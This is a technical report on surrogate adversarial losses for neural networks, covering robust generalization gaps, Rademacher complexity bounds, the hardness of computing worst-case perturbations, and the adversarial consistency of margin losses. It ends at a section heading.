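# Surrogate adversarial losses and what they guarantee about the robust generalization of neural networks

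## The worst-case loss and why its generalization is hard to bound

A surrogate adversarial loss is a tractable upper bound on the worst-case loss, which is the largest loss an adversary can cause by making a small change to a neural network's input. Learning theorists use surrogates to study robust generalization, or whether a network that withstands small changes to its training data also withstands them on new data. They would prefer to use the worst-case loss itself, and for linear classifiers they can. For neural networks, that loss is hard to compute and it is hard to prove anything about its average, so theorists introduced surrogates to avoid both problems.

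In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues noticed that small perturbations of an image, sometimes too small for a person to see, could make a neural network predict the wrong class. Researchers call these perturbed inputs adversarial examples. Adversarial training, a leading defence, searches for harmful perturbations during training and fits the network to the perturbed inputs.

### Robust risk and the robust generalization gap

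Take a classifier $f$, an input $x$ with $d$ coordinates (the pixel values, if $x$ is an image) and its correct label $y$. A loss $\ell(f(x),y)$ measures how badly $f$ does on this pair. The adversary sees the finished classifier and may then replace $x$ with any point of the $\ell_p$ ball of radius $\varepsilon$ around it,

$$B(x)=\{x' : \|x'-x\|_p\le\varepsilon\}.$$

The choice of $p$ settles what "small" means. With $p=\infty$, the most studied case, every coordinate may move by up to $\varepsilon$ independently of the others; with $p=2$ the limit applies to the Euclidean length of the whole change, and with $p=1$ to the sum of the absolute changes. The label stays at $y$ throughout, on the assumption that so small a change does not alter what the image shows. The worst-case loss, also known as the adversarial loss, is then

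$$\tilde\ell(f(x),y)=\max_{x'\in B(x)}\ell(f(x'),y).$$

The robust risk $R_{\text{rob}}(f)$ is the expectation of the worst-case loss over the data distribution, and the empirical robust risk $R_{\text{rob},n}(f)$ is its average over the $n$ training examples. The robust generalization gap is $R_{\text{rob}}(f)-R_{\text{rob},n}(f)$. At $\varepsilon=0$, all three reduce to their ordinary counterparts.

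The gap can be very wide. In *Adversarial Rademacher Complexity of Deep Neural Networks*, Xiao, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained VGG-19, a 19-layer image classifier, on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. They allowed $\ell_\infty$ perturbations of $8/255$, so each colour value could change by at most 8 on the usual scale from 0 to 255. They searched for harmful perturbations with projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that takes small steps along the sign of the loss gradient and returns to the ball whenever a step leaves it. They ran 20 steps in training and 40 in testing.

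| VGG-19 on CIFAR-10 | Training error | Test error | Training error under PGD | Test error under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0% | 10.45% | 100% | 100% |
| Adversarial training | 0% | 26.34% | 0.02% | 58.92% |

The adversarially trained network classifies almost all perturbed training images correctly but misclassifies more than half of the perturbed test images, a gap of 58.90 percentage points. The ordinarily trained network has a robust gap of zero because it misclassifies every perturbed image in both sets, so a small gap is useful only when the training error is also small. The measured errors also depend on the attack. PGD may not find the worst perturbation of an image, so each error under PGD is a lower bound on the worst-case error, and the true gap could be somewhat larger or smaller than the measured one.

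Other networks show the same pattern. In *Rademacher Complexity for Adversarially Robust Generalization*, Yin, Ramchandran and Bartlett (2018) cite an earlier ResNet that reached about 96% accuracy on attacked training images and 47% on attacked test images. According to Xiao and colleagues, later training methods have narrowed the gap on CIFAR-10 to about 20 points, with roughly 80% accuracy in training and 60% in testing. There is also a theoretical reason to expect robust generalization to be harder. Schmidt and colleagues showed that learning to distinguish two well-separated spherical Gaussian distributions in $d$ dimensions requires a constant number of examples in the ordinary setting, but on the order of $\sqrt d$ examples once an adversary may perturb the inputs.

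### Rademacher complexity and uniform convergence

To bound a generalization gap, theorists ask how flexible the class of candidate functions is. Let $\mathcal H$ be the class of loss functions $h(x,y)=\ell(f(x),y)$ obtained as $f$ ranges over a class $\mathcal F$ of classifiers. Draw a random sign $\sigma_i$, plus or minus one with equal probability, for each example in the training sample $S$. Write $h_i$ for the loss that $h$ gives on the $i$th example. The Rademacher complexity of $\mathcal H$ is

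$$\mathfrak R_S(\mathcal H)=\mathbb E_\sigma\Big[\sup_{h\in\mathcal H}\frac{\sigma_1h_1+\dots+\sigma_nh_n}{n}\Big].$$

The supremum picks the function whose losses are high where the signs are positive and low where they are negative. The signs are random, so a class that can match them well can match any pattern. A class with a single member has complexity zero, because its sum has mean zero over the random signs. At the other extreme, if losses lie between 0 and 1 and the class can produce every pattern of zeros and ones on the sample, the best member has loss 1 at each positive sign and 0 elsewhere, and the complexity is $1/2$.

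The standard result, due to Bartlett and Mendelson, turns this quantity into a guarantee. If the loss takes values in $[0,C]$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the draw of the sample, every $f$ in $\mathcal F$ satisfies

$$R(f)\le R_n(f)+2\,\mathfrak R_S(\mathcal H)+3C\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta)}{2n}},$$

where $R$ is the ordinary risk and $R_n$ its average over the sample. With CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, $C=1$ and $\delta=0.01$, the last term is about 0.02. Almost everything therefore turns on the complexity. In the extreme example above, $2\,\mathfrak R_S(\mathcal H)$ equals 1, and the inequality gives no information about a loss that could never exceed 1 anyway.

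For a classifier chosen before anyone looks at the data, the sample average is close to the expectation by the law of large numbers, and no complexity term is needed. But training uses the sample to select the classifier, and so favours functions that look better on those examples than they are. A bound that holds for every $f$ in $\mathcal F$ at once, known as a uniform convergence bound, covers whichever network training produces, however the procedure works. It therefore has to be large enough for the worst function in the class. Yin and colleagues point out that Rademacher complexity measures the largest gap in the class up to constant factors, since there is a matching lower bound. The gap of one particular trained network may still be much smaller.

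Extending all this to adversaries takes one line. The worst-case loss is just another function of $(x,y)$, and it takes values in the same range $[0,C]$ as the loss it came from. So if $\tilde{\mathcal H}$ denotes the class of worst-case losses, then with probability at least $1-\delta$, for every $f$ in $\mathcal F$,

$$R_{\text{rob}}(f)\le R_{\text{rob},n}(f)+2\,\mathfrak R_S(\tilde{\mathcal H})+3C\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

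The quantity $\mathfrak R_S(\tilde{\mathcal H})$ is the adversarial Rademacher complexity. The inequality is easy to prove, but its first two terms are hard to replace with a number or even a formula.

### Stripping off the loss

The loss function applied to the classifier is one part of $\tilde{\mathcal H}$ that is easy to handle. If there are two classes, labeled $+1$ and $-1$, and the sign of a single score $f(x)$ gives the prediction, then $yf(x)$ is positive exactly when the prediction is right. Many losses have the form $\phi(yf(x))$, where $\phi$ is nonincreasing and $\lambda$-Lipschitz, meaning that it changes by at most $\lambda$ times the change in its argument.

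If the loss is $\lambda$-Lipschitz in the score, meaning that it stretches differences between scores by a factor of at most $\lambda$, the contraction inequality of Ledoux and Talagrand gives $\mathfrak R_S(\mathcal H)\le\lambda\,\mathfrak R_S(\mathcal F)$. Here $\mathcal F$ is the class of score functions, $\mathcal H$ is the class obtained by applying the loss to them, and the Rademacher complexity $\mathfrak R_S$ measures how well a class can match random signs on the sample $S$. To bound the complexity of $\mathcal H$, it is therefore enough to bound that of the raw scores.

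The 0-1 loss, whose expectation is the error rate, is not Lipschitz because it jumps from 0 to 1. The usual substitute is the ramp loss, which is 1 when $yf(x)$ is zero or below, 0 when it is at least a chosen $\gamma>0$, and linear in between. Its Lipschitz constant is $1/\gamma$. Since the ramp loss is 1 on every mistake, an upper bound on its expectation also bounds the error rate. With more than two classes, $yf(x)$ is replaced by the margin, which is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class.

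With an adversary present, the step needs one extra observation. Because $\phi$ never increases, raising the loss as far as possible is the same as lowering the score as far as possible:

$$\max_{x'\in B(x)}\phi\big(yf(x')\big)=\phi\Big(\min_{x'\in B(x)}yf(x')\Big).$$

Contraction then applies as before and leaves the class of lowest attainable scores, $\min_{x'\in B(x)} yf(x')$. Khim and Loh (2019) build their analysis in *Adversarial risk bounds via function transformation* on the same exchange and note that it covers the common hinge and cross-entropy losses. The difficulty of the remaining minimum over inputs depends entirely on $f$.

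### Linear classifiers, where the maximum has a formula

Let $f(x)=\langle w,x\rangle$, a weighted sum of the coordinates. A perturbation $v$ changes the score by $\langle w,v\rangle$, and by Hölder's inequality no $v$ with $\|v\|_p\le\varepsilon$ can push this below $-\varepsilon\|w\|_q$, where $1/p+1/q=1$. Some $v$ attains the limit, so

$$\min_{x'\in B(x)}y\langle w,x'\rangle=y\langle w,x\rangle-\varepsilon\|w\|_q.$$

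The adversary lowers the score by exactly $\varepsilon$ times the dual norm of the weights. For $\ell_\infty$ perturbations, the dual norm is the sum of the absolute values of the weights. For example, if $w=(3,-1,2)$, $\varepsilon=0.1$ and $y=+1$, the adversary subtracts 0.1 from the first and third coordinates and adds 0.1 to the second. This lowers the score by 0.6, which would turn a correct score of 0.5 into an incorrect score of $-0.1$.

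Both awkward terms of the robust bound now become manageable. Anyone can compute the empirical robust risk exactly, by evaluating the loss at the lowered scores. The complexity splits in two, since

$$\sum_i\sigma_i\big(y_i\langle w,x_i\rangle-\varepsilon\|w\|_q\big)=\sum_i\sigma_iy_i\langle w,x_i\rangle-\varepsilon\|w\|_q\sum_i\sigma_i .$$

The first sum is the one that appears without an adversary. The second does not involve the inputs at all, and a sum of $n$ random signs has typical size $\sqrt n$, which after division by $n$ becomes $1/\sqrt n$. If $\|w\|_2\le M_2$, $\|w\|_q\le M_q$ and every input has Euclidean length at most $b$, Khim and Loh obtain a complexity of at most

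$$\frac{M_2\,b}{\sqrt n}+\frac{\varepsilon M_q}{2\sqrt n}.$$

Yin and colleagues show that the adversarial term cannot be removed from the complexity bound by a better proof. For $\ell_\infty$ perturbations and weights limited by $\|w\|_r\le W$, they bound the adversarial complexity from above by the ordinary complexity plus $\varepsilon W d^{\,1-1/r}/\sqrt n$. They also bound it from below by the larger of the ordinary complexity and a constant fraction of that term. The term grows like $\sqrt d$ with a Euclidean limit on the weights ($r=2$), but does not depend on dimension with a limit on the sum of absolute weights ($r=1$).

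How much this matters in practice depends on the data. An image with pixel values of order one has a Euclidean length of order $\sqrt d$, so for $r=2$ the ordinary complexity grows at the same rate and the adversary adds only a fraction of order $\varepsilon$. For short or sparse inputs in high dimension, the adversarial term can dominate. Yin and colleagues prove that this term persists in deeper models. When the product of the spectral norms of a network's weight matrices is at most $r$, the complexity of the lowest attainable scores is at least a constant times $r\varepsilon\sqrt{d/n}$, plus a term for the data.

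For linear classifiers, then, a surrogate is unnecessary, but only because the minimum has a formula in terms of the original input $x$ rather than the perturbed one.

### Computing the maximum in a network

A feedforward network alternately multiplies by a weight matrix and applies a simple nonlinear function to each coordinate, usually the ReLU, $\rho(t)=\max\{t,0\}$. The loss is then no longer concave in the input, even with a single hidden layer, and gradient ascent can stop at a peak that is not the highest one in the ball. Evaluating the first term of the robust bound, $R_{\text{rob},n}(f)$, requires solving such a maximization for every training example. The value that PGD finds cannot be substituted for the maximum, because it may be smaller and the inequality could then fail.

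An exact search is possible in principle. Each ReLU is either active, and passes its input on unchanged, or inactive, and outputs zero. Once every ReLU's state is fixed, the network is linear and the problem is easy. But $m$ ReLUs have up to $2^m$ combinations of states, as Katz, Barrett and colleagues explain in *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2017). Their solver, Reluplex, puts off splitting the problem into these cases for as long as it can. They used it to verify properties of a family of aircraft collision-avoidance networks (ACAS Xu) with 300 ReLUs each. By comparison, the first layer of VGG-19 alone has 65,536 ReLUs when applied to a CIFAR-10 image.

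Complexity theory makes it unlikely that a much better general method exists. Katz and colleagues proved that verifying properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, and nobody knows an efficient algorithm for any NP-complete problem. *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* (Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi, 2017) uses that proof to show that finding the worst perturbation in a box is NP-hard.

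Such proofs encode a logic problem in a network's weights. *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks* (2024) starts with a 3-SAT formula, a list of logical conditions on true-or-false variables, and constructs a network from it. The network's maximum output over the unit cube is $n$ if some assignment satisfies the formula, and at most $n-1$ if none does. The unit cube is an $\ell_\infty$ ball of radius $1/2$, so an efficient algorithm that always found the worst input could also efficiently decide whether any given 3-SAT formula can be satisfied.

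Even an approximate solution is hard to compute in general. Weng and colleagues (2018) proved in *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate, within a factor of roughly $\ln n$, the size of the smallest $\ell_1$ perturbation that changes the answer of a network with $n$ neurons.

The limits apply even to networks with one hidden layer. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) shows that approximating the maximum output of such a network within any multiplicative factor is NP-hard. With $m$ hidden neurons and $d$ inputs, the neurons divide the input space into at most about $m^d$ regions on which the network is linear, and an algorithm can find the maximum by checking every region. The paper also proves that no algorithm can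 do substantially better in general, under a standard assumption in complexity theory called the exponential time hypothesis. The worst-case running time therefore grows exponentially with $d$, which is 3072 for a CIFAR-10 image.

These results concern the hardest networks, and a hard network built from a logical puzzle need not resemble a trained one. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) describes a result by Soltanalian that partly addresses this gap. He added independent random noise to every weight and showed that exact verification remains intractable in the corresponding average sense, under a slightly stronger assumption than P ≠ NP. The hardness therefore does not depend on a delicate choice of weights, but training may still produce networks with structure that makes them easier to verify.

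### The worst input moves with the weights

Knowing the exact maximum would let us compute the empirical robust risk, but it would not help us bound the complexity term. That difficulty is statistical, and Xiao and colleagues trace it to an assumption that the usual proofs make implicitly, which is that the sample stays fixed.

The clearest case is layer peeling, which bounds the complexity of an $L$-layer network by that of an $(L-1)$-layer one. Write the network as $f(x)=W_L\,\rho(h(x))$, where $h$ stands for everything below the last layer, and suppose the last weight matrix has norm at most $M_L$. The proof first pulls the factor $M_L$ out of the supremum. It then removes $\rho$ by contraction, at the cost of a factor of 2. What remains is the sum $\sum_i\sigma_i h(x_i)$, which is precisely the sum in the definition of the complexity of the $(L-1)$-layer class. Hence

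$$\mathfrak R_S(\mathcal F_L)\le 2M_L\,\mathfrak R_S(\mathcal F_{L-1}),$$

and repeating the step down to the first layer gives a bound of order $b\,2^L\prod_jM_j/\sqrt n$. Golowich and colleagues later improved the factor $2^L$ to $\sqrt L$.

With an adversary, the network receives the worst input $x_i^{*}(f)$ instead of $x_i$, and this point depends on all the weights, including those of the last layer. For example, suppose a network with one input has $h(x)=x$, the input is $x=1$ with label $+1$, and $\varepsilon=0.5$. If the last weight is $+1$, the adversary lowers the score by moving the input down to 0.5, and if the last weight is $-1$, it does so by moving the input up to 1.5. Changing only the last weight therefore moves the worst input from one end of the interval to the other.

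For the peeling argument this is fatal at the final step. After the same manipulations the remaining sum is

$$\sum_i\sigma_i\,h\big(x_i^{*}(f)\big),\qquad\text{whereas the recursion requires}\qquad\sum_i\sigma_i\,h\big(x_i^{*}(h)\big).$$

The left-hand sum evaluates the smaller network at points chosen against the larger one, while the adversarial complexity of the smaller class uses points chosen against the smaller network itself. Neither sum bounds the other, so the recursion stops. By definition, $x_i^{*}(h)$ is the input that pushes the score of $h$ furthest in the wrong direction, down if the label is $+1$ and up if it is $-1$, which determines which of the two values is larger at each example. But each value is multiplied by a random sign, and a negative sign reverses the comparison, so the inequality goes one way in some terms and the other way in the rest.

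The second standard method, which uses covering numbers, fails at two steps. A cover is a finite list of functions such that every function in the class is within a distance $\zeta$ of one on the list, measured on the sample. Simpler classes have shorter covers, and Dudley's inequality converts the length of the list into a bound on Rademacher complexity. Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky built covers for deep networks one layer at a time, treating the outputs of each layer as fixed data for the next.

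The covering argument checks that two networks $f$ and $f'$ are close by comparing their outputs $f(x_i)$ and $f'(x_i)$ at the same point. Their worst-case losses, however, are evaluated at different points, the inputs $x_i^{*}(f)$ and $x_i^{*}(f')$ that the adversary chooses for each network, so the usual calculation does not apply. Constructing the cover layer by layer also fails. The adversary's choice of input makes the data that reach layer $j$ depend on the weights of later layers, so those data are not fixed when layer $j$ is covered.

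A formula for the worst input would remove the difficulty, as it does for linear classifiers, but no usable formula is known for networks with more than two layers. Xiao and colleagues later found a way to bound the adversarial Rademacher complexity of deep networks without such a formula, but no such method existed in 2018. Yin and colleagues and, independently, Khim and Loh instead replaced the worst-case loss with a larger one that depends only on the weights and the unperturbed input. Yin and colleagues relaxed the maximization to a semidefinite programme for networks with one hidden layer, while Khim and Loh gave the adversary a separate perturbation for every path through a deeper network. In both constructions the sample is fixed again, so the standard proof techniques apply.

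## What counts as a surrogate adversarial loss

Both constructions rely on a short argument that works for any loss at least as large as the worst-case loss. Let $\hat\ell(f,x,y)$ be a number computed from a network $f$ and an unperturbed example $(x,y)$. It is a surrogate adversarial loss for the class $\mathcal F$ if

$$\hat\ell(f,x,y)\;\ge\;\max_{x'\in B(x)}\ell(f(x'),y)\qquad\text{for every }f\in\mathcal F\text{ and every }(x,y).$$

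Khim and Loh express the condition by replacing $f$ with a transformed function whose ordinary loss at $x$ is at least the worst-case loss of $f$ around $x$. For a loss $\phi(yf(x))$ that never increases with the score $yf(x)$, a lower bound on the lowest score the adversary can reach is enough. If $g_f(x,y)\le\min_{x'\in B(x)}yf(x')$, then $\phi(g_f(x,y))$ is a surrogate.

Write $R_{\text{sur}}(f)$ for the expectation of the surrogate loss, $R_{\text{sur},n}(f)$ for its average over the training examples, and $\hat{\mathcal H}$ for the class of surrogate losses obtained as $f$ ranges over $\mathcal F$. If the surrogate takes values in $[0,C]$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$, every $f$ in $\mathcal F$ satisfies

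$$R_{\text{rob}}(f)\;\le\;R_{\text{sur}}(f)\;\le\;R_{\text{sur},n}(f)+2\,\mathfrak R_S(\hat{\mathcal H})+3C\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

The left-hand inequality is the definition averaged over the data distribution, and it holds with certainty. The definition covers every example because the distribution is unknown, and every network because we don't know in advance which one training will produce. The right-hand inequality is the standard Rademacher bound, applied to $\hat{\mathcal H}$ instead of the class of worst-case losses. If the surrogate sometimes exceeds $C$, we can cap it at $C$. The worst-case loss never exceeds $C$, so the capped surrogate is still an upper bound, and by contraction the cap does not increase the complexity bound.

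This chain does not include the empirical robust risk, which is hard to compute. For example, if the average surrogate loss on the training set is 0.30, the complexity term is 0.10 and the confidence term is 0.02, then the robust risk is at most 0.42. Computing this bound does not require finding any worst-case perturbations.

### Four requirements that pull apart

A useful surrogate has to be a valid and tight upper bound on the worst-case loss. It also has to be computable so that we can evaluate $R_{\text{sur},n}(f)$. Finally, the complexity of $\hat{\mathcal H}$ has to be small enough, and simple enough to analyse, for the second term to be useful.

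A surrogate can easily satisfy three of these and fail the fourth. Suppose the loss lies between 0 and 1, and set $\hat\ell=1$ for every network and every example. This surrogate is valid and requires no computation. The class of surrogate losses contains only one function, so its complexity is zero. But the chain then proves only that the robust risk is at most 1 plus a confidence term, which we already knew because the loss never exceeds 1.

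The worst-case loss is also a surrogate for itself. It is valid and has no slack, but it does not meet the other two requirements. The loss at a perturbed input found by an attack is computable and may be very close to the maximum, but it is not valid.

The constant loss also shows that a larger loss need not have a larger Rademacher complexity, which depends on how the losses vary across the class, not on how high they are. A surrogate can therefore have a smaller complexity term than the worst-case loss but still give a worse bound if its average training loss is much higher.

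### The product of norms

The simplest nontrivial surrogate uses a bound on how fast a network's output can change. Suppose $|f(x')-f(x)|\le\Lambda\|x'-x\|_\infty$ for all inputs $x$ and $x'$, so that $\Lambda$ is a Lipschitz constant of $f$. An adversary with radius $\varepsilon$ can then lower the output by at most $\varepsilon\Lambda$.

Finding the smallest such $\Lambda$ is itself hard, but a larger one is easy to get. In their survey *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026) give the rule that makes this possible: when one function feeds into another, the Lipschitz constant of the whole is at most the product of the two constants. The ReLU has constant 1. For $\ell_\infty$ perturbations, a weight matrix $W$ has constant $\|W\|_\infty$, the largest sum of absolute values in any of its rows. For a network with $L$ weight matrices, this gives

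$$\min_{x'\in B(x)}yf(x')\;\ge\;yf(x)-\varepsilon\Lambda(f),\qquad \Lambda(f)=\prod_{j=1}^{L}\|W_j\|_\infty,$$

and the surrogate is $\phi\big(yf(x)-\varepsilon\Lambda(f)\big)$. Computing it takes one ordinary evaluation of the network and some addition and multiplication of weights. With a single layer, $\Lambda(f)$ is the sum of the absolute weights and the bound becomes the exact formula for linear classifiers.

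The complexity is just as easy to handle, since the subtracted term does not depend on the input. If $\Lambda(f)\le M$ throughout the class and $\phi$ is $\lambda$-Lipschitz, the argument used for linear classifiers gives

$$\mathfrak R_S(\hat{\mathcal H})\;\le\;\lambda\Big(\mathfrak R_S(\mathcal F)+\frac{\varepsilon M}{2\sqrt n}\Big).$$

Here $\mathfrak R_S(\mathcal F)$ is the complexity of the network without an adversary, which layer peeling already bounds. With $M=4$, $\varepsilon=0.5$, $\lambda=1$ and 50,000 examples, the extra term is less than 0.005. This surrogate therefore loosens the bound mainly through the training average, where the full $\varepsilon\Lambda(f)$ is subtracted from every score.

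Some theorists add the correction to the risk instead of subtracting it from the score. *Nonasymptotic Bounds for Adversarial Excess Risk under Misspecified Models* (Liu, Jiao and colleagues, 2024) shows that the robust risk is at least the ordinary risk and at most the ordinary risk plus $\varepsilon$ times the Lipschitz constants of the loss and the network. This additive form is convenient in proofs but can be looser. If an example is classified correctly by a large margin, subtracting $\varepsilon\Lambda$ from its score may leave the loss at zero, while the additive form still adds the full correction. Khim and Loh have a similar bound for the cross-entropy loss. It multiplies the product of norms by the average slope of the loss, so examples on a flat part of the loss add little to the bound.

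### A network small enough to check by hand

Consider a network with two inputs and two hidden neurons,

$$f(x)=\max(0,\,x_1+x_2)+\max(0,\,x_1-x_2),$$

and the input $x=(1,0)$ with label $+1$. The clean score is $1+1=2$. Let the adversary change each coordinate by up to 0.5, so that $x_1$ lies between 0.5 and 1.5 and $x_2$ between $-0.5$ and 0.5. Both $x_1+x_2$ and $x_1-x_2$ are then nonnegative everywhere in the ball. The two ReLUs pass their inputs on unchanged, $x_2$ cancels, and $f(x)=2x_1$. The lowest score is therefore exactly 1, at $x_1=0.5$.

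For the product of norms, write the weights as

$$W_1=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&-1\end{pmatrix},\qquad W_2=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The absolute values in each row sum to 2, so $\Lambda(f)=2\times2=4$ and the bound on the score is $2-0.5\times4=0$. Under the ramp loss with $\gamma=1$, the true worst-case loss is 0, but the surrogate loss is 1, the maximum, so the product of norms does no better than the constant here.

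The slack comes from treating the two hidden neurons separately. The adversary can lower $x_1+x_2$ by 1 if both coordinates go down by 0.5, and can lower $x_1-x_2$ by 1 if $x_1$ goes down and $x_2$ goes up. No single perturbation does both, but the product of norms counts both reductions. The network's actual Lipschitz constant is 2, and with that value the bound on the score would be $2-0.5\times2=1$, which is exact. (The additive version would still give a ramp loss of $0+0.5\times2=1$.)

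For any radius $\varepsilon$ up to 1, the lowest score is $2(1-\varepsilon)$. No perturbation within a radius below 1 can therefore change the prediction, but the product of norms guarantees this only for radii below 0.5. In deeper networks the same overcounting can happen at each layer, and the excess factors multiply.

### Three things called a surrogate

The literature uses the word "surrogate" for three different replacements, and only one of them is the subject of the definition above.

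In classification theory, a surrogate is usually a margin loss $\phi$, such as the hinge, logistic or ramp loss, that replaces the 0-1 loss. The 0-1 loss is flat except for a jump, so gradient descent cannot minimise it. With an adversary, papers in this area keep the exact maximum over the ball and study $\max_{x'\in B(x)}\phi(yf(x'))$. They often call the expectation of this quantity the "adversarial surrogate risk", but this report calls it the robust risk for the loss $\phi$.

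A surrogate adversarial loss, as Yin and colleagues and Khim and Loh use the term, replaces the maximum loss over permitted perturbations with an upper bound. The surrogate is at least the worst-case ramp loss, and the ramp loss is at least the 0-1 loss, so $R_{\text{sur}}(f)$ is also an upper bound on the robust error, the share of examples that some permitted perturbation causes the network to misclassify.

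An attack loss, such as the loss at the input that PGD finds, is never larger than the maximum it replaces. Adversarial training minimises an attack loss in practice, and some papers also call this loss a surrogate. It cannot replace $\hat\ell$ in the chain because that would reverse the left-hand inequality.

### When minimising a margin loss fails

When we replace the 0-1 loss with a margin loss, a classifier that nearly minimises the robust margin risk may not nearly minimise the robust error, even if we could compute every maximum exactly. A margin loss is consistent under attack if, for every data distribution, any sequence of classifiers whose robust margin risk approaches its lowest possible value also has a robust error that approaches its lowest possible value.

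Most of the losses in common use are consistent when there is no adversary. Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe showed in 2006 that a convex margin loss is consistent if and only if it is differentiable at zero and its derivative there is negative. The hinge and logistic losses both meet this condition.

The first result showing that convex losses fail against an adversary concerned linear classifiers and calibration, a property related to consistency that is checked at one input at a time. Bao, Scott and Sugiyama (2020) proved in *Calibrated Surrogate Losses for Adversarially Robust Classification* that no convex loss is calibrated to the robust 0-1 loss for linear classifiers. Where both labels are about equally likely, the average of a convex loss is lowest at scores near zero, which are the scores an adversary can most easily push across the boundary. In one of their illustrations, the best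 linear classifier under a hinge loss left 10.4% of the points close enough to the boundary for a perturbation of length 0.1 to reach it, compared with 1.2% under a suitable ramp loss.

The original version of Bao and colleagues' paper also claimed that calibration guarantees consistency. Awasthi, Frank and colleagues (2021) gave a counterexample in *Calibration and Consistency of Adversarial Surrogate Losses*, and Bao and colleagues withdrew the claim in a correction. Awasthi and colleagues also extended the negative result for convex losses to networks with one hidden layer. They found that the ramp loss is consistent within such restricted classes if extra conditions hold, including that the class contains a minimiser of the ramp risk.

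Another disagreement was about the 0-1 loss itself. In *Towards Consistency in Adversarial Classification*, Meunier, Ettedgui and colleagues (2022) objected that earlier papers counted a score of exactly zero as a mistake for both labels. Take a single input whose label is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. A score of zero minimises every convex margin loss there, but under that convention its error is 1, while the best possible error is 1/2. Convex losses would therefore fail even without an adversary. Meunier and colleagues treated zero as a prediction of $+1$ instead, and still found that no convex margin loss is consistent under attack, even when the classifier may be any measurable function.

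Frank and Niles-Weed (2023) settled which losses do work in that unrestricted setting. In *The Adversarial Consistency of Surrogate Risks for Binary Classification*, they proved that a continuous, nonincreasing loss that tends to zero at high scores is consistent under attack if and only if

$$\inf_{\alpha}\tfrac12\big(\phi(\alpha)+\phi(-\alpha)\big)<\phi(0).$$

The left side is the lowest average loss at an input whose two labels are equally likely, so the condition requires that some nonzero score have a strictly lower average loss than a score of zero. A convex loss cannot satisfy it, because the average of its values at $\alpha$ and $-\alpha$ is never below its value at zero. The ramp loss satisfies it, because a score of $\gamma$ gives a loss of 0 or 1 with equal probability, for an average of 1/2, while a score of zero always gives a loss of 1. If the ramp instead ran from $-\gamma$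 to $\gamma$, the average would be 1/2 at every score, including zero, and the condition would fail.

Their counterexample for convex losses has two equally likely classes with the same uniform distribution on a ball of radius $r$. It sets $\varepsilon=2r$, so the adversary can move any point in the ball to any other. The classifier $f_k$ has a score of $1/k$ at the centre and $-1/k$ everywhere else. The adversary defeats it on every example by moving positive examples off the centre and negative ones onto it, so its robust error is 1, whereas always answering $+1$ would give 1/2. But its worst-case hinge loss is $1+1/k$ on every example, and the lowest possible hinge risk for this distribution is 1, so at $k=100$ the classifier is within 1% of the optimal hinge risk. The ramp loss with $\gamma=1$ rules this out, because $f_k$ has a ramp risk of 1 and a constant score of 1 has a ramp risk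 of 1/2.

### How often this matters

Later work suggests that the failure depends on the kind of ambiguity that arises when two classes have identical distributions. Frank (2024) showed in *Adversarial Consistency and the Uniqueness of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* that, for data with a probability density, the common convex losses are consistent exactly when the classifier with the lowest robust error is essentially unique. "Essentially" means that if two optimal classifiers disagree on some region, any labelling of that region is also optimal.

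For two one-dimensional Gaussian classes with equal weight and equal variance, convex losses are consistent if $\varepsilon$ is less than half the distance between the means, but not beyond that radius. At larger radii, the adversary can shift the two classes until they coincide, so no classifier has a robust error below 1/2. Always answering $+1$ and always answering $-1$ both have error 1/2, but most mixtures of the two do worse, so the optimum is no longer unique. If the Gaussians instead share a mean and differ in variance, convex losses are consistent at every radius. Frank also cites a distribution for which uniqueness fails at every positive $\varepsilon$, however small, even though the best classifier without an adversary is unique.

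Ordinary training is in its most favourable case when some classifier has zero robust error. Meunier and colleagues proved that every margin loss that is consistent without an adversary is then also consistent with one. Such a classifier exists, for instance, if points from different classes are always more than $2\varepsilon$ apart. But the result again allows the classifier to be any measurable function, and a network of fixed size may be unable to represent one with zero robust error.

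Consistency also doesn't determine how quickly the robust error approaches its minimum as the surrogate risk does. For the ramp loss, Frank and Niles-Weed proved that the excess robust error, meaning the amount above the lowest possible value, is at most the excess robust ramp risk. *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification* (Frank, 2025) extends linear bounds of this type to all losses that are consistent under attack. Convex losses also get a linear bound if, after the adversary's best attack, the probability of each label stays a fixed distance away from 1/2. Otherwise the rate depends on the distribution. *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* (2025) shows that for some restricted classes, including linear models and networks with one hidden layer, convex losses evaluated at the worst-case perturbation have no useful bound of this kind that holds for all distributions.

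A consistent loss can still rank two classifiers in the wrong order, as *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error* (2025) points out. Suppose one network has a lowest attainable score of 0.1 on every example, and another has 1 on half of the examples and $-1$ on the rest. With $\gamma=1$, their ramp risks are 0.9 and 0.5, so the ramp loss favours the second network, even though its robust error is 50% and the first network's is zero.

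### Why the upper bound survives

These failures all concern which loss to minimise. The chain of inequalities bounds the robust risk of whatever network training produces, but it does not guarantee that minimising the surrogate loss gives a good network. The bound requires only that the margin loss be at least the 0-1 loss at every score, which is true of the hinge loss, the ramp loss, and the logistic loss with a base-2 logarithm.

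In the counterexample, the robust error of $f_k$ is 1 and its hinge risk is $1+1/k$, so the upper bound is valid and almost exact. In the comparison of two networks, the bounds of 0.9 and 0.5 are both correct, even though the network with the higher bound is better. An upper bound remains valid even when a poor training objective produces a bad network or makes the bound too high to be useful.

The hinge loss has no upper limit, but the Rademacher bound requires one. Capping the hinge loss at 1 gives the ramp loss with $\gamma=1$, which also satisfies Frank and Niles-Weed's condition for consistency.

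## The semidefinite surrogate for networks with one hidden layer

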